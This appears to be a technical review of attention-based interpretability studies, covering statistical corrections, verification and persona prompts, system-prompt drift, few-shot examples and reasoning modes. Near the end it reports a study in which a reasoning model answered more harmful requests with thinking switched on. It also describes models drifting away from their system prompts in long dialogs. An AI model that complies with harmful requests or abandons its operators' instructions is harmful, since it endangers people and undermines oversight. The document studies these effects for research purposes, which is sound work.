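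The actual number could be well above or below 51, because the heads all process the same questions and an unusual set can affect many of them at once.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis, deliberately left uncorrected for the number of tests, found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper reports a similar experiment on a version of the language model BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The experiment tested for links between the model's internal states and whether each of 300 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative, and found several that appeared significant. A correction for multiple tests would be expected to remove them.

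The strictest common correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of 1,024 heads would need a p-value below about 0.00005. A gentler one, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{0.05\,k}{1{,}024}$$

It then accepts the first $k$ heads, to try to keep the expected share of false positives among them below 5%. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses a correction of this kind to study heads that attend to words which settle the meaning of an ambiguous noun. It corrects over all heads and training stages together, and 11 heads in its larger model pass.

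Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't help when almost every head really changes. In Mazaheri's experiment, 94 of 96 heads passed the significance test, including most of those in the layers meant for comparison. With enough questions, even a trivial change in wording will produce statistically significant differences in nearly every head. The size of the difference, compared with a neutral control, is then more informative than its p-value.

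Some of the heads with the largest differences will have them by chance, so it is better to choose heads on one set of questions and test them on another. Mazaheri chose a layer using 20 items and later checked the main results on 55 others, where they held up. Takmaz and colleagues chose heads on one set of stories and then switched off the same heads on two other sets.

### A request to verify

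Huang, Zhang and Yu (2026) show in *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* why a neutral control matters and how difficult it is to get right. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that also reads images. It has 32 layers and turns each image into 576 tokens that join the text in the prompt. They asked the model whether a certain object was in a picture, and it often answered yes when the object wasn't there.

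The researchers compared three conditions on 500 questions: no added text, a verification prompt that told the model to check whether it could see the object before answering, and what they call a neutral prompt. They measured attention entropy at the final prompt position, averaged over heads, along with the attention mass on the image and on the instruction. The entropy changes below are relative to the prompt with no added text, and the last two columns are for the verification prompt.

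| Layer | Entropy, verification | Entropy, neutral | Change in mass on image | Mass on instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.8% | −13.3% | −0.171 | 0.60 |
| 11 | +11.2% | +1.2% | −0.025 | 0.44 |
| 14 | +2.1% | −16.6% | −0.028 | 0.40 |
| 15 | −3.2% | −23.0% | −0.021 | 0.39 |
| 16 | −4.4% | −20.5% | −0.040 | 0.39 |
| 23 | +6.2% | +0.7% | −0.002 | 0.15 |
| 31 | +5.6% | +8.4% | −0.008 | 0.28 |

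In layer 15, the verification prompt lowered entropy by only 3.2%, while the neutral prompt lowered it by 23.0%. Attention was therefore about 26% more diffuse with the verification prompt than with the neutral one (0.968 / 0.770 ≈ 1.26). Without the neutral prompt, we would probably conclude that the request to verify did almost nothing in this layer. The neighbouring layers show the same pattern, so layer 15 isn't an outlier among the 32 layers.

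The neutral prompt also encourages caution, with instructions to describe only what is visible, leave out anything the model is unsure of, avoid relying on prior knowledge and use hedging language. It is about 60 words long, compared with 43 for the verification prompt, and most of it is a numbered list. The experiment therefore compares two cautious prompts in different formats. The difference in entropy is real for these prompts, but it could come from the list, the length or the topic of describing rather than from the request to verify.

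Huang and colleagues didn't adjust entropy for length. Dividing by the maximum, $\log n$, would change little, because the image makes the prompt long. If the added text lengthened the prompt from about 620 tokens to 700, the maximum would rise by only 2%. But the text outside the image may have more than doubled, which matters more if heads attend mostly to text. Longer text should normally make attention more diffuse, so length alone is a poor explanation for the neutral prompt's 23.0% fall in entropy. A larger share of attention on the first token or another attention sink could explain it, but the published figures don't show that share separately.

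The pilot study is also a reason for caution. The verification prompt raised entropy in layer 15 by 27.2% on the pilot's 100 questions but lowered it by 3.2% in the main run. The researchers don't explain the reversal or give margins of error for the entropy changes.

When the instruction was added, attention to the image fell in 29 of the 32 layers, and the instruction received 38% to 60% of the attention in the first 16. Some shift is unavoidable, because the attention weights sum to 1 and the added text must take its share from other tokens. But in layer 15, the instruction received 39% of the attention while the image lost only 2.1 percentage points. Most of the instruction's share must have come from other text, such as the first token or the template (or from the question, if the researchers counted it as part of the instruction). The researchers also don't report these shares for the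 neutral prompt, so we can't tell whether asking the model to verify shifted more attention than any other added text would.

Huang and colleagues used the full sets of questions to see how the verification prompt changed the answers. They counted an answer as fixed if it went from wrong to right and as broken if it went from right to wrong.

| Question set | Questions | Fixed | Broken | Change in "yes" answers |
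|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 2,910 | 88 | 89 | −6.4 points |
| Middle | 3,000 | 113 | 91 | −5.4 points |
| Hardest | 3,000 | 198 | 92 | −8.8 points |

If the prompt had no overall benefit, each changed answer would be as likely to be broken as fixed, and the gap between the two counts would typically be about the square root of the number of changed answers. Only the hardest set shows a clear improvement, with a gap of 106 where chance would typically produce about 17. The gap for the middle set was 22, compared with about 14 from chance.

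Based on the figures, almost all the changed answers went from yes to no, about 183 of 204 in the middle set and 277 of 290 in the hardest. The verification prompt may simply have made the model more reluctant to say yes, which helps most when it says yes too often. The model could do this without looking at the image more carefully, and the fall in attention on the image is no evidence that it looked more carefully.

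The researchers then tried using the entropy to predict when the verification prompt would change an answer, so that they could add the prompt only to those questions. In the pilot, layer 30 looked best, with an AUROC of 0.675, but on 489 questions it fell to 0.298, which is worse than guessing. They chose layer 23 instead, which reached 0.60 on the easiest full set and 0.67 on the other two. In a second model, InstructBLIP, attention entropy was close to chance, at about 0.5. Huang and colleagues suggest that attention is less informative in InstructBLIP because it compresses each image into 32 tokens before passing it to the language model. For this model, they used its confidence in its first answer token instead.

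They describe their attention analysis as observational. They didn't intervene on the attention itself, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the more diffuse attention contributed to the extra "no" answers or merely accompanied them.

### Clean and corrupted text

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 300 Wikipedia passages with damaged versions of the same text. They used six kinds of damage, such as adding typing errors, replacing words with synonyms or shuffling the tokens in one stretch. For each of the 144 heads in the smallest GPT-2 model, they calculated the change in normalised entropy, averaged over all positions except the first. The final token is only one of these positions, so the results describe a head's attention across the passage as a whole.

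They also scored each head on how strongly it performs certain jobs, then correlated these scores with the change in entropy. A positive correlation means that higher-scoring heads tended to become more diffuse than other heads when the text was damaged. The table gives the results at a damage rate of 30%.

| Type of damage | Induction | Attending to the previous token | Attending to an earlier copy | Copying |
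|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.27 | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Typing errors | 0.31 | −0.22 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Random tokens | 0.57 | −0.47 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Random words | 0.50 | −0.36 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Synonyms | 0.33 | −0.20 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.61 | −0.67 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

This makes sense for induction heads, because shuffling and random replacement destroy many of the repeated sequences they rely on. A head that always attends one token back can still do so. However, the correlations show only which heads changed more in one direction than others, not whether average entropy rose or fell.

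Comparisons between the rows are less reliable, because a 30% rate does a different amount of damage in each. If each character has a 30% chance of changing, a five-letter word has an 83% chance of containing at least one error ($1 - 0.7^5$), whereas random token replacement leaves about 70% of the tokens intact. Misspelled words also split into different tokens, so the clean and damaged passages no longer match token for token. Only shuffling and random token replacement keep the number of tokens the same.

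In a further analysis, Chan and colleagues averaged the repeated observations of each head and estimated uncertainty by resampling heads. They note that the resulting intervals don't capture how much the results would vary with different passages.

Their best-matched comparison concerns the model's predictions rather than its attention. They compared an attack that picks replacement tokens to make the text as hard as possible for the model to predict with random replacements at the same positions. At the 30% rate, the smallest GPT-2's average prediction loss rose from 3.92 on clean text to 8.52 with random tokens and 11.03 with the attack. Replacing tokens at random therefore accounts for 4.60 of the attack's 7.11 increase, and the attack's choice of tokens accounts for the other 2.51.

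## What do role, expert and self-referring prompts change?

Telling a model that it is an expert can concentrate the final token's attention in some models and spread it out in others. *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)* gives the most direct evidence. It tests the common belief that such prompts, by naming the task, make a model's internal activity sparser and its answers more stable.

### A math expert in three models

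The researchers took about 200 questions from each of three areas (mathematics, strict output formats and common sense) and asked each question with five different openings:

- no prefix
- a tag with the right subject, such as `RouteTag=math`
- a tag with the wrong subject
- a meaningless tag of the same form and similar length
- an expert instruction, such as "You are a Math Expert. Please solve the problem step by step."

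For each subject, they listed keywords, such as "equation" and "integer" for mathematics. They then measured the attention mass on these words from the last prompt token, in the last layer only. They left out special tokens, such as the start-of-text marker, and rescaled the other weights to sum to 1. The table shows how this mass changed relative to prompts with no prefix.

| Model | Correct tag | Expert instruction |
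|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.039 | −0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.041 | −0.040 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.015 | +0.016 |

The directions were the same at the first generated token. The researchers suggest that the prefix partly replaces the question's keywords as a cue in Llama and Qwen, and reinforces them in Mistral. They didn't test either explanation.

The changes in attention were only weakly related to how stable the answers were. The researchers correlated the change in keyword attention at the first generated token with the change in the model's uncertainty about each next word. With the expert instruction, the correlation was 0.23 in Qwen, 0.12 in Llama and −0.07 in Mistral. Even in Qwen, the change in attention accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the change in uncertainty. The p-values are tiny, but they imply about 3,000 observations, five times the number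 of questions. The researchers generated five answers per question, so they may have counted each answer as a separate observation.

A longer prompt alone could explain the falls, because any attention on the prefix is taken from other tokens. If the prefix takes a share $p$ and the other tokens keep their proportions, a keyword mass of $K$ falls by $Kp$. With a keyword mass of 0.2, the prefix would need to take 20% of the attention to produce the whole fall of 0.04, which is quite possible.

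If dilution were the only cause, the expert instruction should produce a larger fall than the tag because it is roughly twice as long, but the two falls are almost equal. However, some expert instructions contain keywords themselves. The one for common sense includes the phrase "choose the most plausible option", which contains three of the five words the researchers started from when they built that subject's list. If they counted these words, the added keyword attention could have hidden some of the dilution. It could also account for part of Mistral's rise, which dilution can't explain.

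The researchers report how the meaningless tag affected sparsity, but not how it affected attention. They measure sparsity on a scale from 0 (every entry of an internal vector has the same size) to 1 (only one entry isn't zero). The meaningless tag hardly changed sparsity, while correct tags and expert instructions lowered it by between 0.003 and 0.017 in the early and middle layers, although they are commonly believed to raise it. Length therefore doesn't explain the change in sparsity. It may still explain the change in attention, because a prefix can draw attention away from keywords without making the vectors less sparse. Attention figures for the meaningless tag could have helped settle this. The researchers don't report attention figures for the wrong tag either, so we can't tell whether naming the right subject matters.

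### Questions about the model itself

An informal, exploratory analysis compared questions about the model, such as "Who are you?", with factual ones, such as "What is photosynthesis?" It used the average attention entropy in each layer to calculate a ratio:

$$F = 1 - \frac{H_{\text{self}}}{H_{\text{fact}}}$$

A positive $F$ means that attention is more concentrated for questions about the model. The analysis covers three models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The table gives the change in $F$. A layer counts as changed if $F$ rose or fell by at least 0.01.

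| Model | Average change | Layers that fell | Layers that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.023 | 69% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | −0.093 | 81% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.048 | 29% | 21% |

The author thinks tuning made Llama and Mistral treat the two kinds of question more alike, while Qwen kept them distinct. One suggested reason is that Chinese often leaves out pronouns, so a model trained on a lot of Chinese might need a separate way to keep track of who is speaking. But Qwen's average of +0.048 is misleading, because more of its layers fell than rose. The six layers that rose must have risen by more than 0.2 on average to produce that figure. The author also notes that Qwen shows almost no pattern outside the first few layers.

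The evidence is thin, as the author acknowledges. Crashes limited Qwen to 20 prompts, compared with 30 for Llama and Mistral. The author calls layer-level entropy a noisy statistic and says it doesn't show which tokens receive the attention. The models also differ in much more than the languages in their training data, and only one of the three is strongly multilingual.

The analysis averages over all the heads in a layer and doesn't single out the final token, so we can't treat its results as a comparison of final-token attention.

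Prompt length and formatting are alternative explanations. "Who are you?" has about 5 tokens with the start-of-text marker, and "What is photosynthesis?" has about 7. Under uniform attention, the final token's entropy would be 1.61 nats for the first and 1.95 for the second, so length alone would make $F$ 0.17. If both versions of a model received the same bare text, this effect would largely cancel. But if only the tuned version received a chat template with 20 extra tokens, its $F$ would be about 0.02, a change of −0.15 that has nothing to do with how the model represents itself. The author proposed controlling for token position, comparing Chinese with English questions in Qwen, and intervening on individual heads.

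### Fading attention to the system prompt

A role usually sits in the system prompt, the instructions at the start of a conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and measured how well one copy followed its prompt after each round. Over eight rounds, that copy gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow the other copy's.

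To look for a cause, Li and colleagues tracked the attention mass on the system prompt in 12 conversations. It stayed fairly level within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The published curves are for one head of the much smaller LLaMA2-7B, and the researchers describe drift and fading attention as occurring together.

They then tried to restore attention to the system prompt. Their method, split-softmax, raises the prompt's attention mass from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights so that the total is still 1. With $k = 0.5$, a mass of 0.10 becomes 0.32. For a given loss of accuracy on general-knowledge questions, split-softmax kept the 70B model in its role at least as well as repeating the system prompt did. But boosting attention to an instruction could reduce drift whatever its cause, so the method's success doesn't establish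 the cause.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, studies the fading more closely. If a prompt has $P$ tokens and $t$ tokens follow it, a head with uniform attention gives the prompt a share of $P/(P+t)$. A 100-token prompt gets 50% of the attention after 100 more tokens and 9% after 1,000. Adding a number $b$ to the prompt's attention scores changes the share to

$$\frac{P e^b}{P e^b + t}$$

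This share stays constant if $b$ grows as $\log t$.

Xiang followed two different prompts with the same human-written text, so any remaining difference in the residual stream had to come from the prompts. In the Pythia models, the difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the length of the shared text and $\alpha$ was between about 0.55 and 0.7 in the deeper layers. At $\alpha = 0.6$, ten times as much text reduces the difference to about a quarter. The difference shrank faster in trained models than in untrained ones. In the smallest model, this speedup began before the first token had become an attention sink, so sinks didn't start it.

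Adding a bias to counteract the dilution stopped the forgetting early in training, which is better causal evidence than a falling attention curve. A mild bias also made models follow instructions better, but they started to echo the instructions. In conversations with several turns, a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with $\log t$ and had the same average size. The benefit therefore came from extra attention to the instruction rather than from offsetting the decline in attention over time.

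Attention sinks complicate measurements of this fading. *SinkTrack* (2026) reports that attention to the opening tokens generally falls as a model writes, while the first token keeps a high share. If researchers count that token as part of the system prompt, the prompt's total share can stay high even as attention to the instruction fades. Removing the sink can also raise the instruction's share without any change in wording. A training method in *FocuSFT* (2026) almost eliminated the sink, and attention to system and user prompts rose from 7% to 27%.

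Later work confirms that drift still occurs but does not establish fading attention as the main cause. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift across 23 leading models from 10 organizations in long coding sessions. Some models drifted almost immediately, others only after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. Conversation length alone does not easily explain these differences. *Drift No More?* (2025) treats drift as a random process that stays within limits, rather than as a steady decline. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (September 2026) still describes attention decay as a hypothesized contributor.

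A model can also pick up its role from its own earlier replies. In a preliminary experiment in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), researchers edited only the keys and values that Qwen 3 32B had stored for its past replies, and this changed the persona in its next reply. Low attention to the system prompt therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost access to the persona.

### How a persona reaches the answer

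Even at the start of a conversation, much of a persona's effect does not pass through the final prompt token. In *As X, Do Y*, Xu (2026) gave Gemma-2-2B eight detailed personas, such as a doctor or an engineer, and three tasks. Xu estimated what each persona added to the residual stream at the final prompt token and subtracted it in layer 14, which hardly changed the answers.

| Condition | Answers with at least one phrase typical of the persona |
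|---|---|
| Persona in the prompt | 16 of 24 |
| Same prompt, persona's effect subtracted at the last token | 15 of 24 |
| No persona in the prompt | 1 of 24 |

Xu concludes that the generated tokens attend back to the persona's description. This is plausible, but Xu didn't test this by blocking that attention, and later layers at the last prompt token could also have attended to the description again. In either case, a single measurement of the final token's attention would miss much of the persona's effect over a whole answer.

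A persona can also change an answer with almost no change in attention to the relevant content. Shin (2026), in *Persona Lenses*, showed models that process images a web page and asked where a certain person would look and for how long. Shin compared people who love a subject with people who dislike it. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, asking it first to write a note about what the person would notice widened the gap in predicted viewing time by 18 percentage points for fashion and 19 for travel. The gap in the late layers' attention to the relevant part of the page grew by only 0.001 and 0.010. (Shin measured attention from the tokens of the answer.)

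When Shin blocked the late layers' attention to that part of the page, 86% of the note's effect remained for fashion and 46% for travel. The note itself can indicate the answer, so the model depends less on attention to the page.

Shin also trained versions of the same model to follow personas without a note. Late-layer attention in these versions also changed little, but blocking attention to the relevant part of the page in every layer removed most of the persona's effect. A model may therefore depend on attention that hardly differs between two prompts. Shin registered twelve predictions about attention in advance, and six failed.

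### Which heads carry a persona?

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, looked for the attention heads that produce a persona's effect. They gave Llama 3.2 1B multiple-choice questions and changed one word of its role, for example from "good student" to "bad student". This keeps the prompts the same length and avoids the dilution problem. They chose questions that the model answered correctly with one role and wrongly with the other. Then they copied each head's output from the correct run into the wrong one (activation patching) and measured how the correct answer's score changed.

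Of the twelve heads that stood out, eight raised the correct answer's score and four lowered it. The researchers then examined these heads' attention, weighted by the value vectors. Five of them consistently gave more attention to the identity word when it named a racial group. Some important heads therefore also differ in attention, but a search for attention differences might not have singled them out, because many of the model's other heads could show the same differences without affecting the answer.

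In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that respond to personas by measuring how each head's output changed when they asked a model to be, for example, humorous or evil. They scored each head by how much its change contributed to the total change in its layer. The same three heads in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B scored highly for all six personas, as did three in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen, switching off high-scoring heads in layer 20 and two other layers made the model express the personas much less, while switching off random heads didn't. The researchers didn't use attention weights to find these heads, so their result doesn't show whether the heads' attention differs between personas.

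The location in Llama fits an experiment by Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*. They had Llama-3.1-8B play a terse nurse, but replaced its stored keys and values with those from a run as an anxious programming student. Replacing them in layers 9 to 20 made the nurse talk like the student, in reasonably varied language. Replacing them in layers 1 to 8 had no such effect, and replacing them in layers 21 to 31 produced repetitive text. The experiment covers only one pair of personas, and the imported keys and values included those from the student's replies. Swapping them also changed both where heads attend and what they retrieve.

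*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) directly changed the final token's attention when models were asked about their own internal state. The researchers inserted a concept into the residual stream at one of ten positions and asked the model which position it was. Activation patching at the final prompt token identified a few important heads. When the researchers forced these heads to attend to the token just after a different position, that position became the most common answer in all three models tested. This is strong evidence that where these heads attend helps determine the model's answer.

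Researchers can also rank heads by attention and by patching effect, then compare the two lists. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) does this for a formatting cue instead of a persona. A prompt for Qwen3 can include an empty "thinking" block, which signals that the model should answer without reasoning first. Further training shifted the model's internal state towards reasoning anyway. Copying one head's output from the trained Qwen3-8B into the original reproduced 44% of this shift, and that head was in the top 0.2% of heads by attention to the empty block. In all three model sizes tested, the three heads with the largest patching effects were in the top 5% by attention. Attention would have narrowed the search considerably, but the top 5% still includes dozens of heads, and patching was needed to identify the most important ones.

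## What do worked examples and step-by-step reasoning change?

Worked examples and written reasoning can add hundreds of tokens for a model to attend to, far more than most role prompts add. A few-shot prompt includes some solved examples before the question, unlike a zero-shot prompt, which has none. In step-by-step, or chain-of-thought, prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The clearest result on attention comes from an experiment that kept the text fixed and changed only which parts of the prompt could exchange information.

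### How attention divides among examples

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used prompts that list pairs, such as countries and their capitals, and end with a country alone, so the model has to work out the task from the pairs. They studied function vector heads, which bring a representation of the task to the final token. From Gemma-2-2B's 208 heads, they chose the 20 whose typical output on intact prompts most helped the model on prompts with shuffled answers.

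They ran each prompt twice. In the normal run, each example could attend to the ones before it. In the restricted run, they blocked attention between the examples, and between the examples and the question, so that only the final token could combine them. They then added up the heads' attention on each example, rescaled the totals to sum to 1, and calculated the centre and normalized entropy. The centre is the average position of the attention. With ten examples, it is 5.5 if all get equal shares and higher if the later ones get more. The normalized entropy is 1 if all the examples get equal shares.

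The table shows the change from the restricted run to the normal run. In the last two rows, about two thirds of the examples are ambiguous. For instance, "let: let" could show the past tense or simple copying, while "make: made" can only show the past tense.

| Task and measure | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, centre | 2.18 → 2.16 | 3.28 → 3.08 | 5.98 → 5.44 |
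| Capitals, entropy | 0.978 → 0.977 | 0.987 → 0.991 | 0.993 → 0.994 |
| Ambiguous past tense, entropy | 0.971 → 0.848 | 0.980 → 0.893 | 0.983 → 0.881 |
| Ambiguous capital letters, entropy | 0.996 → 0.855 | 0.992 → 0.901 | 0.986 → 0.910 |

On ordinary tasks with ten examples, attention leaned towards the later examples in the restricted run and moved back to the middle in the normal one. With three examples, the centre of attention instead moved slightly later in four of the five ordinary tasks. Entropy stayed close to 1 throughout.

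With ambiguous examples, entropy fell for all five tasks at all three example counts, by an average of 0.12 with three examples and 0.07 with ten. A small fall in entropy can accompany a large shift in attention. In the past-tense task with ten examples, the three unambiguous examples received 32% of the attention in the restricted run and 61% in the normal run. If three examples share 61% equally and the other seven share 39% equally, the normalized entropy is still 0.91. Normalized entropy can therefore be near 0.9 even when the preference is strong, so the share of attention on the informative examples is easier to interpret.

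This entropy also differs from the usual one because it treats each example as a single unit. A head that attends to one token in each of ten examples scores 1 on this measure. The same head would score 0.56 if the entropy were calculated over the individual tokens of a 60-token prompt.

To find out why unambiguous examples attract attention, the researchers replaced the keys of ambiguous examples with those of unambiguous examples from other prompts that had the same number of tokens. The preference disappeared, and attention again depended mostly on position. They did this in the restricted run, so the keys reflected each example by itself.

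Letting the examples exchange information could improve the task representation in two ways. It could change where the final token attends, through the queries and keys, or it could improve the information in the value vectors. Wang and colleagues separated these by taking the queries and keys from one run and the values from the other. They added the resulting task representation to a prompt with no examples and measured how often the model then performed the task. If $F(QK, V)$ is this accuracy, with 0 for the restricted run and 1 for the normal one, the contribution of the queries and keys is

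$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

The experiments covered 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, number of examples and order. The queries and keys added at least 5 percentage points in 146 of them, and the values did so in 56. In the 90 combinations with ordinary tasks, the queries and keys added that much in 37 and the values in 17, while neither did in 48.

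This is good causal evidence that concentrating attention on clear examples is useful, because the researchers changed the attention while keeping the values fixed. However, they measured how well the representation worked in a different prompt, not how often the model answered the original one correctly. The tasks were also simple, each mapping one word or phrase to another.

The researchers also tested whether the preference comes from the final question or from the examples. They took the final token's query from a prompt in which they had replaced either the question or the examples. For most ambiguous tasks, replacing the question reduced the total attention on the examples, while replacing the examples changed which of them received attention. The exception was the capital-letter tasks, where the question had more influence on which examples received attention.

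### Do strong models ignore worked examples?

Earlier work on arithmetic suggested that the details of examples matter little. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, gave Google's PaLM-62B school mathematics problems with worked examples, then replaced the numbers in the examples with Greek letters. The model solved 27.4% of the problems with the original examples, 25.7% with the Greek letters, and 10.1% when the examples gave only answers. Heat maps of the attention for randomly chosen questions looked nearly identical with numbers and with letters, and the researchers concluded that the model was presumably solving the problems the same way.

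The similarity is less informative than it looks, because one of the main comparisons shows the first layer, where queries and keys depend only on each token and its position. If the replacements keep the number of tokens the same, the unchanged tokens keep the same queries and keys, and so the same attention weights relative to one another. The maps would look alike in that layer however the model solved the problem. The researchers report that the similarity also holds in higher layers, which is better evidence, but it still comes from heat maps for a few questions.

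Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that recent models tend to ignore worked examples in mathematics. Their main heat maps show one head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B on one randomly chosen problem, where the generated tokens attend little to the examples. The paper also includes maps for every layer, averaged over heads.

The colours are hard to interpret because they use a logarithmic scale. A weight $a$ gets a colour value of roughly $1 + \ln(a)/15$, with a minimum of 0. If each of 1,000 example tokens has a weight of 0.0005, its colour value is 0.49, and together the examples hold half of the attention. If each has a weight of 0.00001, the colour value is 0.23 and the examples hold only 1%. The claim is about the total attention on the examples, which the maps don't give. Even a small total in the last layer wouldn't show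 that the model ignored the examples, because it could have used them in earlier layers.

The noise tests are more convincing. The researchers replaced half the tokens in the examples with "XXX", shuffled the words, or replaced every word. In most settings, accuracy hardly fell, especially for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. These models can evidently solve the problems without the examples' content.

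Some of the paper's other results suggest that the models do use the examples, even though they don't need them. When the scoring program counted only the last number in an answer, examples raised the scores because they led the models to use a format that the program could read. Examples also changed which problems a model solved. Llama-3.1-8B got 183 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were in both groups. The examples therefore led the model to solve 92 problems it had missed and miss 91 it had solved, which together make up 14% of the total. The researchers used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. Any added text might have a similar effect, though. Repeating the count with the scrambled examples would show how much of the effect comes from the examples'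 content.

The two lines of research are compatible because, in the experiments with pairs, the model can identify the task only from the examples, whereas a mathematics problem already includes its task. Cheng and colleagues also found that worked examples still helped older models, such as LLaMA2-7B.

### Direct and step-by-step answers

Comparing direct with step-by-step answers raises the problem of where to measure attention. At the end of the prompt, a model that answers directly is about to write its answer, but a model that reasons first is about to write something like "First". If the second model is measured after its reasoning instead, both are about to answer, but the second has much more text to attend to.

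*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 2,000 questions about tables. Reasoning raised accuracy from 62% to 67% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57% to 62% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also raised the share of attention on the table in the middle and late layers, averaged over all the generated tokens.

Some of that increase must come from the reasoning itself, which often copies cells from the table. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the tokens of the final answer. Attention to the table was then higher than with direct answers only in early layers, by 1.85% in layer 1 of Llama and by between 1.5% and 13.6% in layers 1 to 4 of Qwen. In the middle and late layers, it was slightly lower. The paper's highlighted takeaway, that the increase in the middle and late layers persists in this analysis, is misleading.

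The researchers suggest that later layers can attend to the written reasoning instead of the table because the reasoning already contains the relevant information. This is plausible, since a model asked which nation won the most gold medals can copy "China" from a sentence it has just written, such as "China won 13, the most."

However, their measure supports this only indirectly. They divide the attention on the table by the attention on the whole input (the system prompt, the table and the question), which excludes the reasoning. If the reasoning took half the attention from every part of the input, the table's share would stay the same. This keeps simple dilution from lowering the share, but it also means that a lower share doesn't directly show that attention moved to the reasoning.

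The explanation could still be right. Suppose a head gives 50% of its attention to the first token, 40% to the table and 10% to the question. With reasoning, it still gives 50% to the first token, but gives 35% to the reasoning, 10% to the table and 5% to the question. The table's share of the attention on the input, which excludes the reasoning, then falls from 40% to 15% (10 of 65 points). But a shift from the table to the question would also lower that share, so the researchers would need to report how much attention the reasoning receives to tell the two shifts apart.

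They interpret the increase in early layers as a sign that reasoning makes the model rely more on the table when it answers. That seems premature, because in the first few layers a token's query mostly reflects the token itself and nearby tokens, and reasoning also increases the distance to the table.

The small fall in late layers may not matter much for some models. In TAMA, a Llama model trained on table tasks, blocking attention to the table in the first quarter of the layers lowered accuracy by 58.8 points, while blocking it in the last quarter lowered accuracy by only 6.5. In the Qwen models, blocking any quarter caused a large drop.

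### Thinking switched on or off

Reasoning models usually write a long "thought" in a marked block before they answer. A user can try to prevent this by filling in the block in advance. In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) filled it with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The models often reasoned anyway, especially on hard questions. QwQ-32B did so on 349 of 1,319 GSM8K problems and on 28 of 30 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

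The researchers measured attention from the final prompt token in layers 21 to 30, averaged it over heads, and left out the first three tokens as attention sinks. Distill-14B is a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

| Model | What it did next | Attention on question | Attention on prefilled thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Answered directly | 11.9% | 66.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoned anyway | 14.8% | 59.4% |
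| Qwen3-32B | Answered directly | 21.8% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoned anyway | 25.5% | 38.9% |
| Distill-14B | Answered directly | 14.4% | 51.0% |
| Distill-14B | Reasoned anyway | 18.8% | 44.2% |

All three models attended more to the question when they went on to reason. The prefilled thought is identical in every prompt, so this comparison is better controlled than one between direct and step-by-step answers. But the questions that trigger reasoning are harder and may be longer. If every token kept the same relative weight, questions 23% to 38% longer would produce the whole increase.

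We can check this against the other column, which gives the share of attention on the prefilled thought. If a longer question simply took attention from everything else, that share would fall to 64.0% in QwQ-32B, 38.5% in Qwen3-32B and 48.4% in Distill-14B. It actually fell to 38.9% in Qwen3-32B, so question length could explain the whole pattern in that model. In QwQ-32B and Distill-14B, the share fell several points further than question length would predict.

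Zhu and colleagues then took the cases in which a model had reasoned anyway and blocked the generated tokens from attending to the question. The model switched to a direct answer in 13.5% to 25.7% of these cases on GSM8K, in 4.3% to 6.5% on a harder set, and in none on AIME. Access to the question therefore sometimes affects whether the models reason, but in most cases they still reasoned without it.

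This doesn't test the pattern in the table, because the block began after the model had processed the prompt and so didn't change the final prompt token's attention. The block also makes the accuracy results hard to interpret. QwQ-32B got only 16 of the 47 switched GSM8K problems right, which could be because it didn't reason or because it could no longer attend to the question.

Thinking can also affect safety. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found that Qwen3-4B gave harmful responses to 22.9% of harmful requests with thinking on and 15.4% with it off. When the model predicted the first token of its response with thinking on, one head in layer 10 attended mainly to the word "assistant" in the chat template. With thinking off, the text contains an empty thinking block, and the head attended to the space inside it. The researchers suggest that such heads help the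 model refuse by reducing its tendency to rationalize the request.

But when thinking was on, there was no empty block for the head to attend to. A head that always attends to some recent template token might show the same shift. The first token also has a different role in each case, since it starts a thought when thinking is on and an answer when it is off.

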